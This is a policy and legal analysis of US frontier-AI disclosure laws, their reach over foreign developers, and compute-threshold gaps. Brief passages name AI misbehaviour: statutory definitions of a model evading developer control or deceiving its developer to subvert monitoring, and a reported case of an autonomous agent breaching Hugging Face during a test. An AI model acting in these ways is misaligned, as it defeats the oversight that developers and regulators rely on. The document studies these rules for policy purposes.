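# The reach of US disclosure rules for AI capabilities, and the case for international reporting

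## Capability disclosure and the US rules that call for it

Capability disclosure is a public or confidential report by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer on what its model can do and what risks follow. It mainly concerns the few companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These companies usually know far more about their models than any outsider, because they can test a model for months before release or use it internally without releasing it. Disclosure rules require them to share some of that knowledge with governments and the public.

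At the start of December 2026, the binding American rules are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report. Congress has passed no equivalent, though a bill, the FRONTIER Act, awaits action in the House. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Critics sometimes call rules of this kind "US-only", which can mean either that a rule covers only US companies or that it covers all companies but can be enforced only against those with people or assets in the United States.

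### From a test to a disclosure

To find out whether its model is dangerous, a developer first specifies a route to harm, such as a novice making a known pathogen, and a threshold, the level of help at which the developer would consider the risk serious. It then needs a test that serves as a proxy for the harm.

In biology, evaluators cannot safely let people attempt the dangerous work itself, so they may ask the model to diagnose failed laboratory procedures and compare its answers with those of specialists. A more direct method is an uplift trial, in which two groups attempt the same harmless task, one with the model and the other with ordinary internet search. If 12 of 100 people succeed with search alone and 30 of 100 succeed with the model, the uplift is 18 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. To test cyberattack capability, evaluators give the model hacking tools in a sealed copy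 of a computer network and record whether it finds a flaw, takes over one machine, moves on to others and reaches the target. To test automated AI research, they give the model engineering work, such as making a training program run faster, and compare the result with what skilled engineers achieve in a fixed number of hours.

The score depends heavily on how the evaluators run the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests will look harmless unless they also test a version without the refusals. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 65% when p = 0.1 and k = 10. A developer can therefore report the same model's success rate as 10% or 65%, and readers need to know which measure it chose. The developer then compares the result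 with its threshold, decides what safeguards the model needs and whether to release it, and writes up some of this in a document called a system card or model card.

State law leaves most of these choices with the company. Policy analyst Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests. The New York law, in the amended text published by the New York State Senate, requires the largest developers to describe how they set and assess their thresholds and to comply with that description. A company with thorough tests will have more to disclose than a company with weak ones, and both can be within the law.

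The laws do define the kind of danger that matters. In New York, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Gluck finds California's definition identical. Two of the tests described above fit this list awkwardly. A model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge throughout is not obviously acting without meaningful human oversight. Automated AI research is not on the list, so it counts only to the extent that it leads to one of the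 listed harms.

### Which models and developers the rules cover

The codified text in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A compute threshold is a figure like 10^26, above which a legal duty applies. It is based on how much compute training used rather than how dangerous the model is, and capable models can fall below it, but a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model.

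A common approximation for the number of operations used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it processes). If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, the formula uses only the active ones. A model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The New York definition also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run has ended.

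A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Both states place heavier duties on a *large* frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. New York uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep the 10^26 figure but consider spending as well as revenue, over the preceding 36 months. Under the Act, a large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, while a very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A well-funded young company that had spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $60 million would therefore avoid the states' heavier duties but fall under the federal ones.

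Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. New York's law sets no separate threshold for these models. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which fits the publication of weights well. The House bill goes a little further and lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

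### Five kinds of disclosure

The published safety framework sets out a company's procedures in advance. New York requires large frontier developers to cover ten subjects in this framework, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. Developers must review it at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The framework describes what the company promises to measure, but it does not report what any particular model can do.

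New York's rule requires every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue can therefore comply without publishing any capability results. The report can take the form of a system card. Companies may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

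A company can use a powerful model internally every day long before that report is due. Large developers cover this interval by sending the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, they go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and are exempt from the state's public-records law.

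An incident report concerns something that has already happened. New York's text counts four events as critical safety incidents:

- access to, alteration of or theft of a frontier model's weights, without authority, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

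The injury condition narrows the duty considerably. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was harmed, the first item would not apply. The House bill drops this condition for both weights and loss of control, so it would require a report of the same theft. Of the New York events, only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

The reporting deadlines also differ. According to Gluck, California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that discovered an incident on 4 January would have to report it to New York by 7 January and to California by 19 January. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require notice to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.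 According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York requires this notice in addition to the 72-hour report.

Government access before release differs from all of these because officials can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. The amended RAISE Act does not require developers to provide this access, and Gluck's comparison lists no such requirement for SB 53. At the federal level, access is voluntary, through the review under Executive Order 14409. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that tests AI models.

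### The instruments and their status

The federal government once tried to make reporting compulsory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to report the training of powerful models, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and given companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The state laws adopted the 10^26 threshold.

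The table shows the rules as of the start of December 2026. The Paypers reports that Illinois's requirements are similar to California's but also include independent compliance audits. It does not name a receiving agency or a penalty for Illinois, so those cells contain dashes.

| Instrument and status | Who | What | When | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: law in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers (10^26 operations); more duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, release report, internal-use summary, incident reports | Framework review yearly; report by release; summary every 3 months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Public; Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
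| New York RAISE Act, as amended: law not yet in force, effective 1 January 2027 | Same two groups | The same four disclosures, plus registration of large developers | As California, but incidents in 72 hours; registration by 1 January 2027, renewed every 2 years | Public; DIGIT; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | Large developers: up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failure to register |
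| Illinois SB 315: law not yet in force, effective at the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Requirements similar to California's, plus independent compliance audits | From the start of 2027 | – | – |
| Executive Order 14409: voluntary scheme | Developers that agree to take part | Review of a model by the government | Before release | Federal government | None |
| White House accord, September 2026: voluntary scheme | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | No statutory deadline | Auditor and board committee | None |
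| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced: bill | Frontier developers, with added duties for large and very large ones | The same four disclosures; registration and compliance audit (large); licensed outside assessment (very large) | Incidents in 72 or 24 hours; internal-use summary every 3 months; audit yearly; outside assessment at least every 6 months | Public; a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement for 24-hour notices | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per violation per day for breach of an emergency order |

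New York has amended its RAISE Act, but descriptions of the earlier version still circulate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original article with one modelled closely on California's SB 53. Besides having a different deadline structure, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which RAISE does not, and lacks RAISE's express limit to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

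New York adds a registration requirement of its own. A large developer must file a statement of its names, offices, principal owners and three contacts, and pay a share of the programme's costs. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The requirements may also grow without new legislation, since the office can consider further reporting or publication requirements under the rulemaking power set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

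The state penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large", and New York's maximum for a repeat violation is 0.6%. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic release report and report incidents, but the civil penalties in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* apply to large frontier developers, and Gluck describes California's enforcement clause in the same way. Publicity and the prospect of an investigation may do more than the fines to secure compliance, though this has not yet been tested under New York's law.

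Lawyers at Crowell & Moring think the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting by the most advanced developers. That seems right as a description of what the big American companies must now prepare for, but the standard's legal basis is less secure. An executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and Congress could displace the state rules altogether.

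The White House accord does not fill the federal gap. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These arrangements check a company from within, and a court cannot enforce them. An auditor may well learn a great deal about a model's capabilities without the public learning any of it.

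The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws by requiring a check on whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it. Large developers would be audited for compliance every year. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and very large developers would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after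 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

In return, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the fields it covers. Its targets, according to the same summary, are the California, New York and Illinois laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the sponsors, but their bargain is now in doubt. After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Trahan published an outline on 19 November under which the bill would override only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text had not been published. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require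 disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, a capability that the state definitions leave out. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a rival bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. It would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing, with a further revenue test of $500 million for operators that offer them to others. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill's definition of an incident might not cover that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)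 explains that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, and that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu wants a vote before the present Congress ends in January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses and must be reintroduced.

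## What US law can demand of a foreign company, and what it can enforce

A state's legal authority takes three forms. *Jurisdiction to prescribe* is its authority to make rules for particular conduct or persons. *Jurisdiction to adjudicate* is its courts' authority to decide a case against a particular defendant. *Jurisdiction to enforce* is its authority and practical power to make someone obey the rule or pay the penalty.

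International law gives states much more freedom to make rules than to enforce them abroad. A state may make rules about events on its territory, about its own nationals anywhere, and about conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Its officials may not seize property or collect a fine in another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after a French steamer and a Turkish one collided on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. The court held that Turkey could prosecute the French officer, who had since come ashore at Constantinople. Turkish police could not have arrested him in France without French consent.

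Congress could therefore require every company that sells AI services to Americans to publish a safety report, wherever the company is based. A company in Hangzhou that sold to them without publishing one would be breaking a valid US law, but American officials might have no way to make it comply if it had no staff or property in the United States.

### The wording of the three instruments

California's law has the least language about territory. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), refers to the developer only as a "person" and sets no condition on that person's nationality or the place of training. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law has no specific language about a developer's activity within California. Gluck notes that Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders.

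But a law without a territorial limit does not automatically apply everywhere. California's courts presume that a state statute does not govern events outside the state unless the legislature clearly expressed that intention or a court can reasonably infer it. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime that non-residents had worked elsewhere. A court could likewise apply SB 53 to a model offered to Californians without extending it to everything the developer does in its home country. However, the legislature asked courts to construe the act liberally, which supports a broader reading.

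The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bases its scope on the model instead of the company. Its duties apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model trained in China and sold to customers in Manhattan meets that condition. The act's definition of a person lists individuals, companies, partnerships and "any other nongovernmental organization", and doesn't mention nationality. The word "nongovernmental" suggests that the definition excludes a laboratory run directly by a foreign government.

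The federal bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts only entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" as frontier developers. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this as "any entity" operating in such commerce. The bill's definitions of deployment and of a foundation model also include the commerce condition, and a foundation model must be "made available or used" in such commerce.

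| Instrument | What links it to a developer | Nationality test | Requirement to appoint a US agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A person has trained a frontier model | None | None |
| RAISE Act | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The entity operates in interstate or foreign commerce | None | None |

None of the three instruments contains a nationality test, so they are not limited to American companies. A few provisions favour domestic institutions. New York exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, but not by a university in Beijing or Paris. All three instruments also exclude lawful activity of the US federal government from the definition of catastrophic risk, but not lawful activity of other governments.

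### The presumption against extraterritoriality

How far a federal statute reaches depends on both its wording and the limits of Congress's power. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange, then sued in New York because the alleged fraud began at the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, applying the presumption that "when a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none."

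The investors had pointed out that the securities statute defined interstate commerce to include commerce between the United States and foreign countries. The Court held that such a general reference does not overcome the presumption. It had taken the same view in 1991, when it refused to apply federal employment discrimination law to an American working in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" is also a general reference, and it probably would not overcome the presumption either.

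*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test for whether a US statute covers a case involving foreign conduct. A court first asks whether the statute clearly and affirmatively indicates that it applies abroad. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If so, the court may apply the statute as a domestic application, even if other conduct happened overseas.

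The European Community had sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco under the federal racketeering statute, accusing it of taking part in a scheme to launder drug money. The statute covers enterprises affecting "interstate or foreign commerce". The Court found that some of the statute's criminal provisions applied abroad, because they incorporated other crimes that Congress had expressly extended overseas. But it allowed private parties to sue only for injuries suffered in the United States. It also explained that the enterprise must affect commerce directly involving the United States, such as US trade with another country, so trade between China and Germany would not be enough.

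The Court narrowed the second step in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, accused its former European distributors of selling copies under its trademarks, mostly in Europe. The trademark statute covers all commerce that Congress may regulate, yet the Court again found no clear indication that it applied abroad. Five justices held that the infringing use of the mark in commerce must occur in the United States, so harm felt there does not make foreign conduct domestic. The other four agreed that the lower court's judgment could not stand, but would have applied the statute to foreign conduct likely to confuse consumers in the United States.

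#### A duty triggered by deployment

The bill requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model, and that requirement fits this method well. The relevant conduct is making the model available to a third party, and a developer that sells access to Americans does that in the United States, even if it trained the model in Hangzhou.

The developer might reply that it acts only in China, where its servers answer each request. A federal appeals court rejected a similar defence in *Spanski Enterprises v. Telewizja Polska* (2018). A Polish broadcaster had streamed copyrighted programmes from Poland to viewers in the United States. The court held that the infringing performance took place on the viewers' screens, so it was a domestic violation. The ruling predates the Supreme Court's decision in *Abitron*, but its reasoning still seems sound because it relies on the broadcaster's conduct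 in the United States, not just on harm there.

#### A duty about training or internal use

Duties about what happens inside a foreign laboratory are much harder to defend. If the bill's internal-use summaries were disputed, the government could argue that the statute's focus is the report, which the developer must deliver in Washington, and that failing to deliver it there is domestic conduct. The developer could answer that the duty concerns its staff using its model on its own machines in China, and that the only connection to the United States is a possible future harm. *Abitron* strengthens the developer's argument. A court would have to choose between these descriptions with little guidance from the bill's text.

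The bill's definitions could also limit its reach. If "foreign commerce" means commerce involving the United States, a model that a Chinese laboratory uses only internally and only for the Chinese market may not count as a foundation model. The bill would then not cover that model, even if the same laboratory sold an older one to Americans.

The spending threshold raises a similar problem. The bill counts AI development expenditures "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A laboratory could spend $3 billion on Chinese engineers, electricity and cloud services, yet little of it might count towards the $1 billion threshold for large developers, in which case the laboratory would avoid the heavier duties. A court might read the phrase more broadly, but a foreign developer could reasonably argue that such spending falls outside it.

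The federal registration clause shows that the drafters paid little attention to territory. New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in New York State" without a current filing. The federal clause uses almost the same wording but drops the reference to New York without replacing it with the United States. Read literally, it would bar a large Chinese developer from training a model in China without filing in Washington. A court would almost certainly read it more narrowly because of the presumption against extraterritoriality.

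Under the bill's incident-reporting rules, the 24-hour notice of imminent danger goes to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over such incident". For an incident in Hangzhou, that agency could be the local police. The Commerce Department would receive only the separate, slower report, if the duty applied to the incident at all.

Congress could settle most of this by stating which duties apply to conduct abroad and what connection with the United States they require. It did this after the 1991 decision on employment law, when it extended the statute to American citizens working abroad for American-controlled employers. After *Morrison*, it tried to restore the government's power to bring securities-fraud cases over certain foreign conduct. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act would give the government a much stronger claim to information about foreign training and internal use, but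 that information would be just as hard to collect.

### Bringing the company before a court

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is authority over the particular defendant. The Fourteenth Amendment limits this authority for state courts. A company can be sued on any kind of claim where it is "at home", usually where it is incorporated or headquartered. Elsewhere, it can be sued only if it deliberately sought business or other contact with the state and the claim arises from or relates to that contact.

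Selling nationwide may not be enough to satisfy this test in any particular state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey was injured by a British company's machine. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor, but no more than four had reached New Jersey, and the Supreme Court held that the state's courts lacked jurisdiction. A developer that takes monthly payments from thousands of New Yorkers has a much closer connection with New York than that company had with New Jersey. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a consumer sue a Canadian company in California for allegedly taking data from his device there, even though the company treated Californians no differently from customers elsewhere.

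Under Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can hear a federal claim against a foreign defendant that no single state's courts could reach, if doing so is constitutional. The court counts the defendant's contacts with the whole country. If a laboratory had 50,000 American subscribers, 85 of them in Wyoming, a federal court could consider all 50,000, while a Wyoming court applying state law could consider only the 85.

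*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) may have enlarged this power. Americans harmed by attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority, but lower courts held that they lacked jurisdiction over both organisations. Congress responded with a statute that treats certain conduct by the two, including payments to the families of attackers, as consent to suit. The Supreme Court upheld the statute and ruled that the Fifth Amendment, which restrains the federal government, does not impose the same jurisdictional limits as the Fourteenth, which restrains the states. The limits on states exist partly to stop one state from intruding on another's authority, whereas the federal government conducts foreign relations for the whole country.

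*Fuld* does not give federal courts authority over every foreign company. The Court did not decide the Fifth Amendment's outer limits, and it stressed that the statute in that case covered a narrow group of defendants, involved conduct connected to the United States, and reflected the foreign-policy judgement of Congress and the President. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable clause on consent or service of court papers. Congress could add one, for example by treating the sale of frontier-model access to Americans as consent to suits about the required reports. Even without such a clause, the existing federal rule would probably be enough to give courts authority over a laboratory with many paying American users.

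### Further limits on the states

Even when a state court can hear the case, the Constitution restricts what a state may regulate. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce, and courts infer from it some limits on state law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a general rule that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small enclosures, although almost all of its pork came from other states. The ban survived because it applied equally to Californian and outside producers.

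*Ross* helps SB 53 and the RAISE Act because both treat local and outside developers alike. But the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. New York's scope clause reduces the risk that the RAISE Act would be treated as such a law. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by the government-relations firm MultiState, suggests the clause could protect the act from a Commerce Clause challenge. The protection is greatest for the release report. But a single deployment in New York also brings the model's internal use within the act's wording, and a foreign developer could object that New York has little legitimate interest in how the developer's engineers work in Hangzhou.

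*Ross* was about trade between American states, and courts have been stricter when state measures affect foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local property tax on Japanese shipping containers that Japan already taxed in full. The Court was concerned about double taxation and interference with the federal government's ability to speak with one voice in foreign trade. Conflicting disclosure demands from California, New York and China could support a similar complaint, although a disclosure duty is not a tax.

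The closest precedent concerns a California law that required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust victims and their heirs find unpaid claims, and an insurer that refused to comply could lose its licence. The federal government had meanwhile reached an agreement with Germany that favoured a voluntary international process. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the President's policy displaced the state law.

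The insurers won *Garamendi* because California's demand clearly conflicted with an established federal policy. The decision does not invalidate state AI disclosure laws merely because foreign companies must obey them. If a President agreed with China to exchange AI incident reports confidentially between governments, a state's demand for overlapping reports from Chinese developers would be easier to challenge. California's AI act already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

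### A laboratory in Hangzhou

Suppose Congress has enacted the FRONTIER Act as introduced. A private laboratory in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access through its own website to 50,000 Americans at $20 a month. Its servers, staff and bank accounts are all in China. The laboratory has not published the release report that the Act requires. This is the strongest kind of case for the government because the duty depends on deployment to Americans and applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue or spending.

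#### The demand and the suit

The Commerce Department writes to the laboratory to ask for the report. The laboratory can ignore the letter because it has no American office for officials to visit and the bill does not require it to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers. The US Attorney General then sues for penalties and an order to comply. A state attorney general who has opted in to receive incident reports could also sue.

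The US government must first formally notify the defendant. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which US legal papers go to China's Ministry of Justice for delivery. The convention covers "civil or commercial" matters, and China could argue that a government's suit for a penalty is neither. China may also refuse a request that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security.

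Refusal or delay does not necessarily end the case. An American judge may still give judgment if the government used a method the convention allows, six months have passed, and no certificate of delivery has arrived despite every reasonable effort to obtain one. The judge might also authorise another method of service, such as email. American district courts disagree about whether the convention permits service by email on defendants in China, which has objected to service by post.

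#### The default judgment

If the laboratory does not respond, the government asks for a default judgment. The judge must still be satisfied that the court has jurisdiction, since a judgment without it is void. The government should be able to show jurisdiction, because the laboratory has 50,000 paying customers and the claim is about the service sold to them.

The bill's maximum penalty for one missing report is $1 million a day. The laboratory's American subscriptions bring in $12 million a year, so the maximum penalty would equal a full year of American revenue after twelve days. If the court waited six months for the convention's procedure, the maximum penalty would reach about $180 million. A judge could award much less, and the Constitution forbids grossly disproportionate fines, but the laboratory could hardly treat an enforceable award as a routine business expense.

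#### The attempt to collect

The government could seize the laboratory's property in the United States to satisfy the judgment, but in this example the laboratory has none. The judgment would become useful if the laboratory later opened an American office or acquired assets in the country. The government could also gain leverage by putting pressure on the laboratory's payment processors, suppliers and other business partners.

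To collect in China, the government would need a Chinese court to recognise the judgment. Chinese law allows this under a treaty or through reciprocity, unless the judgment offends basic legal principles, sovereignty, security or the public interest. China and the United States have no general treaty on recognising judgments, but Chinese courts have enforced some American ones. In 2017, for example, a court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles judgment in a private dispute over a sale of shares.

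That precedent would help a customer seeking a refund more than it would help the US government collect a fine. Courts generally do not enforce another country's penal or tax laws. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Even if the penalty is called civil, a court can look at whether the payment compensates an injured person or punishes a wrong against the state. The FRONTIER Act's penalty goes to the government and compensates nobody. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court also allows judges to refuse the part of a foreign damages award that clearly exceeds the actual loss, which would make a penalty that does not depend on any loss even harder to collect.

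The laboratory's assets might also be safe in a country friendlier to the United States. In *United States v Inkley* (1989), the US government tried to collect bail money in England from a British man who had left the United States while on bail. It had already obtained a civil judgment against him in Florida, but the English Court of Appeal refused the claim because its real purpose was to enforce American public law.

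American courts protect defendants in the same way. The uniform statute that most states have adopted for recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. Some members of Congress want stronger protection against foreign censorship penalties. In September 2026, the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) announced the HOMEFRONT Act, a bill to prevent American courts and agencies from enforcing these penalties and to let Americans subject to them sue in federal court. The bill would make it awkward for the US government to complain when a Chinese court refused to collect an American penalty, even though it does not concern AI disclosure.

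#### The attempt to obtain the records

The government may care more about the model's test results than about the money. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In Chinese legal usage, "law enforcement" commonly includes administrative regulators, so the article could cover the Commerce Department as well as a court or prosecutor.

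A report that the laboratory publishes on its own website is less clearly within Article 36, because it goes to the public and not to a foreign authority. Confidential incident reports and documents demanded in a lawsuit are much closer to what the article prohibits. Chinese rules on state secrets and the export of "important data" could also prevent publication. The FRONTIER Act permits redactions to comply with "Federal or State law" but does not mention foreign law. The laboratory would have to rely on another ground, such as protecting trade secrets, which might not cover everything that Beijing wanted withheld.

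American courts do not automatically excuse a company because of such a conflict. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), a case about a French aircraft that crashed in Iowa, the Supreme Court held that an American court can order a party before it to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids disclosure. In deciding whether to do so, the judge weighs the importance of the documents, the other country's interests and other ways of obtaining the information.

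Whether such an order works depends on what the defendant has to lose in the United States. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. Two of the banks had American branches, and the third held accounts at American banks. The Hangzhou laboratory has no American branches or bank accounts. If it hands over the records without permission from the Chinese authorities, China's Data Security Law allows fines of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) in serious cases and lets the authorities close the business. Chinese officials can enforce those penalties in Hangzhou, so the laboratory would have good reason to put Chinese law ahead of the American order.

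## Developers and models that a US framework misses

The hypothetical laboratory in Hangzhou had to report to the United States because it trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Real Chinese laboratories that publish their training figures have used far fewer, so US law would not require them to report even if American officials could enforce the requirement.

A *reporting gap* is information about a model that a disclosure framework is meant to collect but does not. In a *definition gap*, the model or its developer falls outside the wording of the law. In an *enforcement gap*, the law covers the developer but nobody can make it comply. In a *visibility gap*, nobody outside the developer knows that the model exists. Legislators can close a definition gap by rewriting the definition, but this may only turn it into an enforcement gap. If Congress lowered the reporting threshold to 10^24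 operations, the Chinese company DeepSeek would have to file a report, but an American court would struggle to make it do so.

### How far foreign models fall below the compute threshold

The estimate of six operations per active parameter per token covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. About two of the six operations process the token, and about four calculate how to adjust the parameter.

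DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. Even if all 671 billion of its parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25, still below the threshold.

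Chinese developers have published similar figures for some of their 2026 models. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train an older model, so its token count below includes both stages of training.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times |
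| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 17 times |
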